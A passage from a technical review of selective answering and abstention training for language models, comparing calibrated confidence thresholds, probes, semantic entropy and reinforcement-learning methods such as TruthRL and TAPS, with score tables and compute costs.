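The table compares this with letting the model decide, using the prompt line that offers "I abstain" as a reply. Scores are points gained per hundred questions compared with always abstaining, where a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns the threshold. The last column shows the score for releasing every right answer and abstaining on the rest.

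| Threshold | Coverage, model decides | Coverage, external threshold | Score, model decides | Score, external threshold | Score, perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 2.5 | 9.2 | 23.7 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 11.9 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.5 | 0.1 | 4.7 |

At 0.5, the external threshold scored higher for all 12 checkpoints. But at matched coverage, Moon found no clear evidence that P(True) picked better questions to answer than the models did. The higher score probably came from answering more questions, since the models were far too cautious at this threshold. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be conclusive, and at 0.9 neither method did much better than abstaining every time.

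#### When the calibration data don't match

Those results used labeled answers from the test questions to calibrate P(True), with each question's probability based on labels for the others. Moon then calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored below always abstaining and 7.1 points below the models' own decisions. Calibrating on PopQA and applying it to TriviaQA made the system too cautious, but it still beat the models' own decisions by 10.4 points at a threshold of 0.5.

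Miscalibration can make a system answer too often or too rarely, so its direction matters. PopQA includes many obscure subjects, so a P(True) score that is usually trustworthy on TriviaQA probably overstates the chance of being right on PopQA. An operator who moves a system to harder questions without collecting new labels may therefore release many wrong answers while believing that the threshold still limits the risk.

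Skipping calibration was also costly. With raw P(True) scores and a threshold of 0.75, the average score was 10 points below always abstaining.

### Mathematics with heavy penalties

On difficult mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues found a clearer advantage for training. When errors carried a penalty, models trained for a single penalty outscored another model whose answers were withheld if its stated confidence fell below a cut-off, especially when the penalty was high.

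Their explanation is that a model solving a hard problem may have to decide whether more work is worthwhile before it has a finished answer to judge, and the right choice depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Training for a particular penalty can influence that choice, whereas a cut-off applies only after the model has finished. Further work usually helps less on short factual questions.

High penalties also cause problems for any method that relies on a probability. With a penalty of 10, a model has to recognize when its chance of being right is above 91%, and there may be few answers near that level to calibrate against. On OLMo 3, Moon's external threshold earned points at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.75, but at 0.9 it scored worse than always abstaining.

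Zhang and colleagues' comparison avoids this difficulty because it sets the cut-off by coverage, which requires only a good ranking. Their finding that selective answering can match TruthRL is therefore compatible with Mohamadi and colleagues' result. An estimator may rank answers as well as a trained model does and still lose points because its probabilities are wrong at the relevant threshold. The trained model's advantage might also shrink against a calibrated probe.

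### What each approach costs

The table summarizes the practical differences. "Marked answers" are the model's own answers with labels showing whether each is right.

| Approach | Labels | Work before use | Extra work per question | Changing the level of caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | None | None | None | Edit the prompt, with unreliable results |
| Abstention fine-tuning | Marked answers | Fine-tuning | None | Usually retrain |
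| Ternary reward | Reference answers and a grader | Reinforcement learning | None | Retrain |
| Semantic entropy | None for ranking | None | About ten more answers, compared by meaning | Move the cut-off |
| Probe | Marked answers | Fit a small classifier | Almost none | Move the cut-off |
| Learned selector | Marked answers | Fine-tune a second set of weights | One scoring step | Move the cut-off |
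| TAPS with a probe | Reference answers and marked answers | Reinforcement learning, then fit the probe | Almost none | Move the cut-off |

Selective answering needs labeled questions whenever the cut-off has to correspond to a real probability or error rate, even if the confidence estimator needs none. A modest number can be enough. When Moon calibrated P(True) for OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, the system scored worse than always abstaining with 100 labeled questions, better with 200, and only a little better still with 2,540. But the labeled questions have to resemble those the system will receive, and a probe needs new labels after the model changes.

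Training TAPS takes no less compute than training TruthRL. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, both made eight passes through up to 10,000 questions, generating five responses per question on each pass, or about 400,000 responses per model. Four graphics processors trained the model while another four ran the grader. TAPS saves compute mainly if the developer would have trained the model for accuracy anyway, as many do.

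Terven and colleagues' twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours on one machine, or about 2 hours each. The three selectors took 1.9 hours in total, plus 1.8 hours to prepare the answers. A single selector therefore took about as long as a single reinforcement-learning run, and the time saved came from reusing the answers for all three.

A model trained to abstain can decline faster than one that uses selective answering, because it needs no second step and doesn't have to write a full answer first. A probe needs access to the model's hidden states, which companies usually don't provide when they offer a model only as an online service, whereas semantic entropy needs only the text of the answers.

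The extra step also provides useful information. In Moon's experiments with OLMo 3, the model trained to abstain did nearly as well as an external check that looked only at the question, but fell further behind one that also read the finished answer.

After deployment, an operator can change an inference-time cut-off in seconds, while how often TruthRL abstained was hard to adjust even by retraining. Its coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 in eight of the nine settings. In a further test, Qwen 2.5 answered almost everything when abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer. Raising the reward to −0.9 cut coverage sharply, and further increases had little effect.

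The way GRPO scales rewards may explain this jump. In a group with only abstentions and wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether abstaining earns −0.9 or 0. But Wei and colleagues' original TruthRL models did abstain more as the reward rose, and so did Mohamadi and colleagues' models as the penalty rose.

Mohamadi and colleagues also got some control from a set of trained models by running them in sequence. Each problem goes to the most cautious model first, then to a less cautious one each time a model abstains. On the mathematics problems, five models in sequence got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, with an average of 1.6 attempts per problem. Leaving out the model trained without a penalty gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. The model trained with a penalty of 1 got similar results alone, with 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong, so using several models added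 little at that level of caution.
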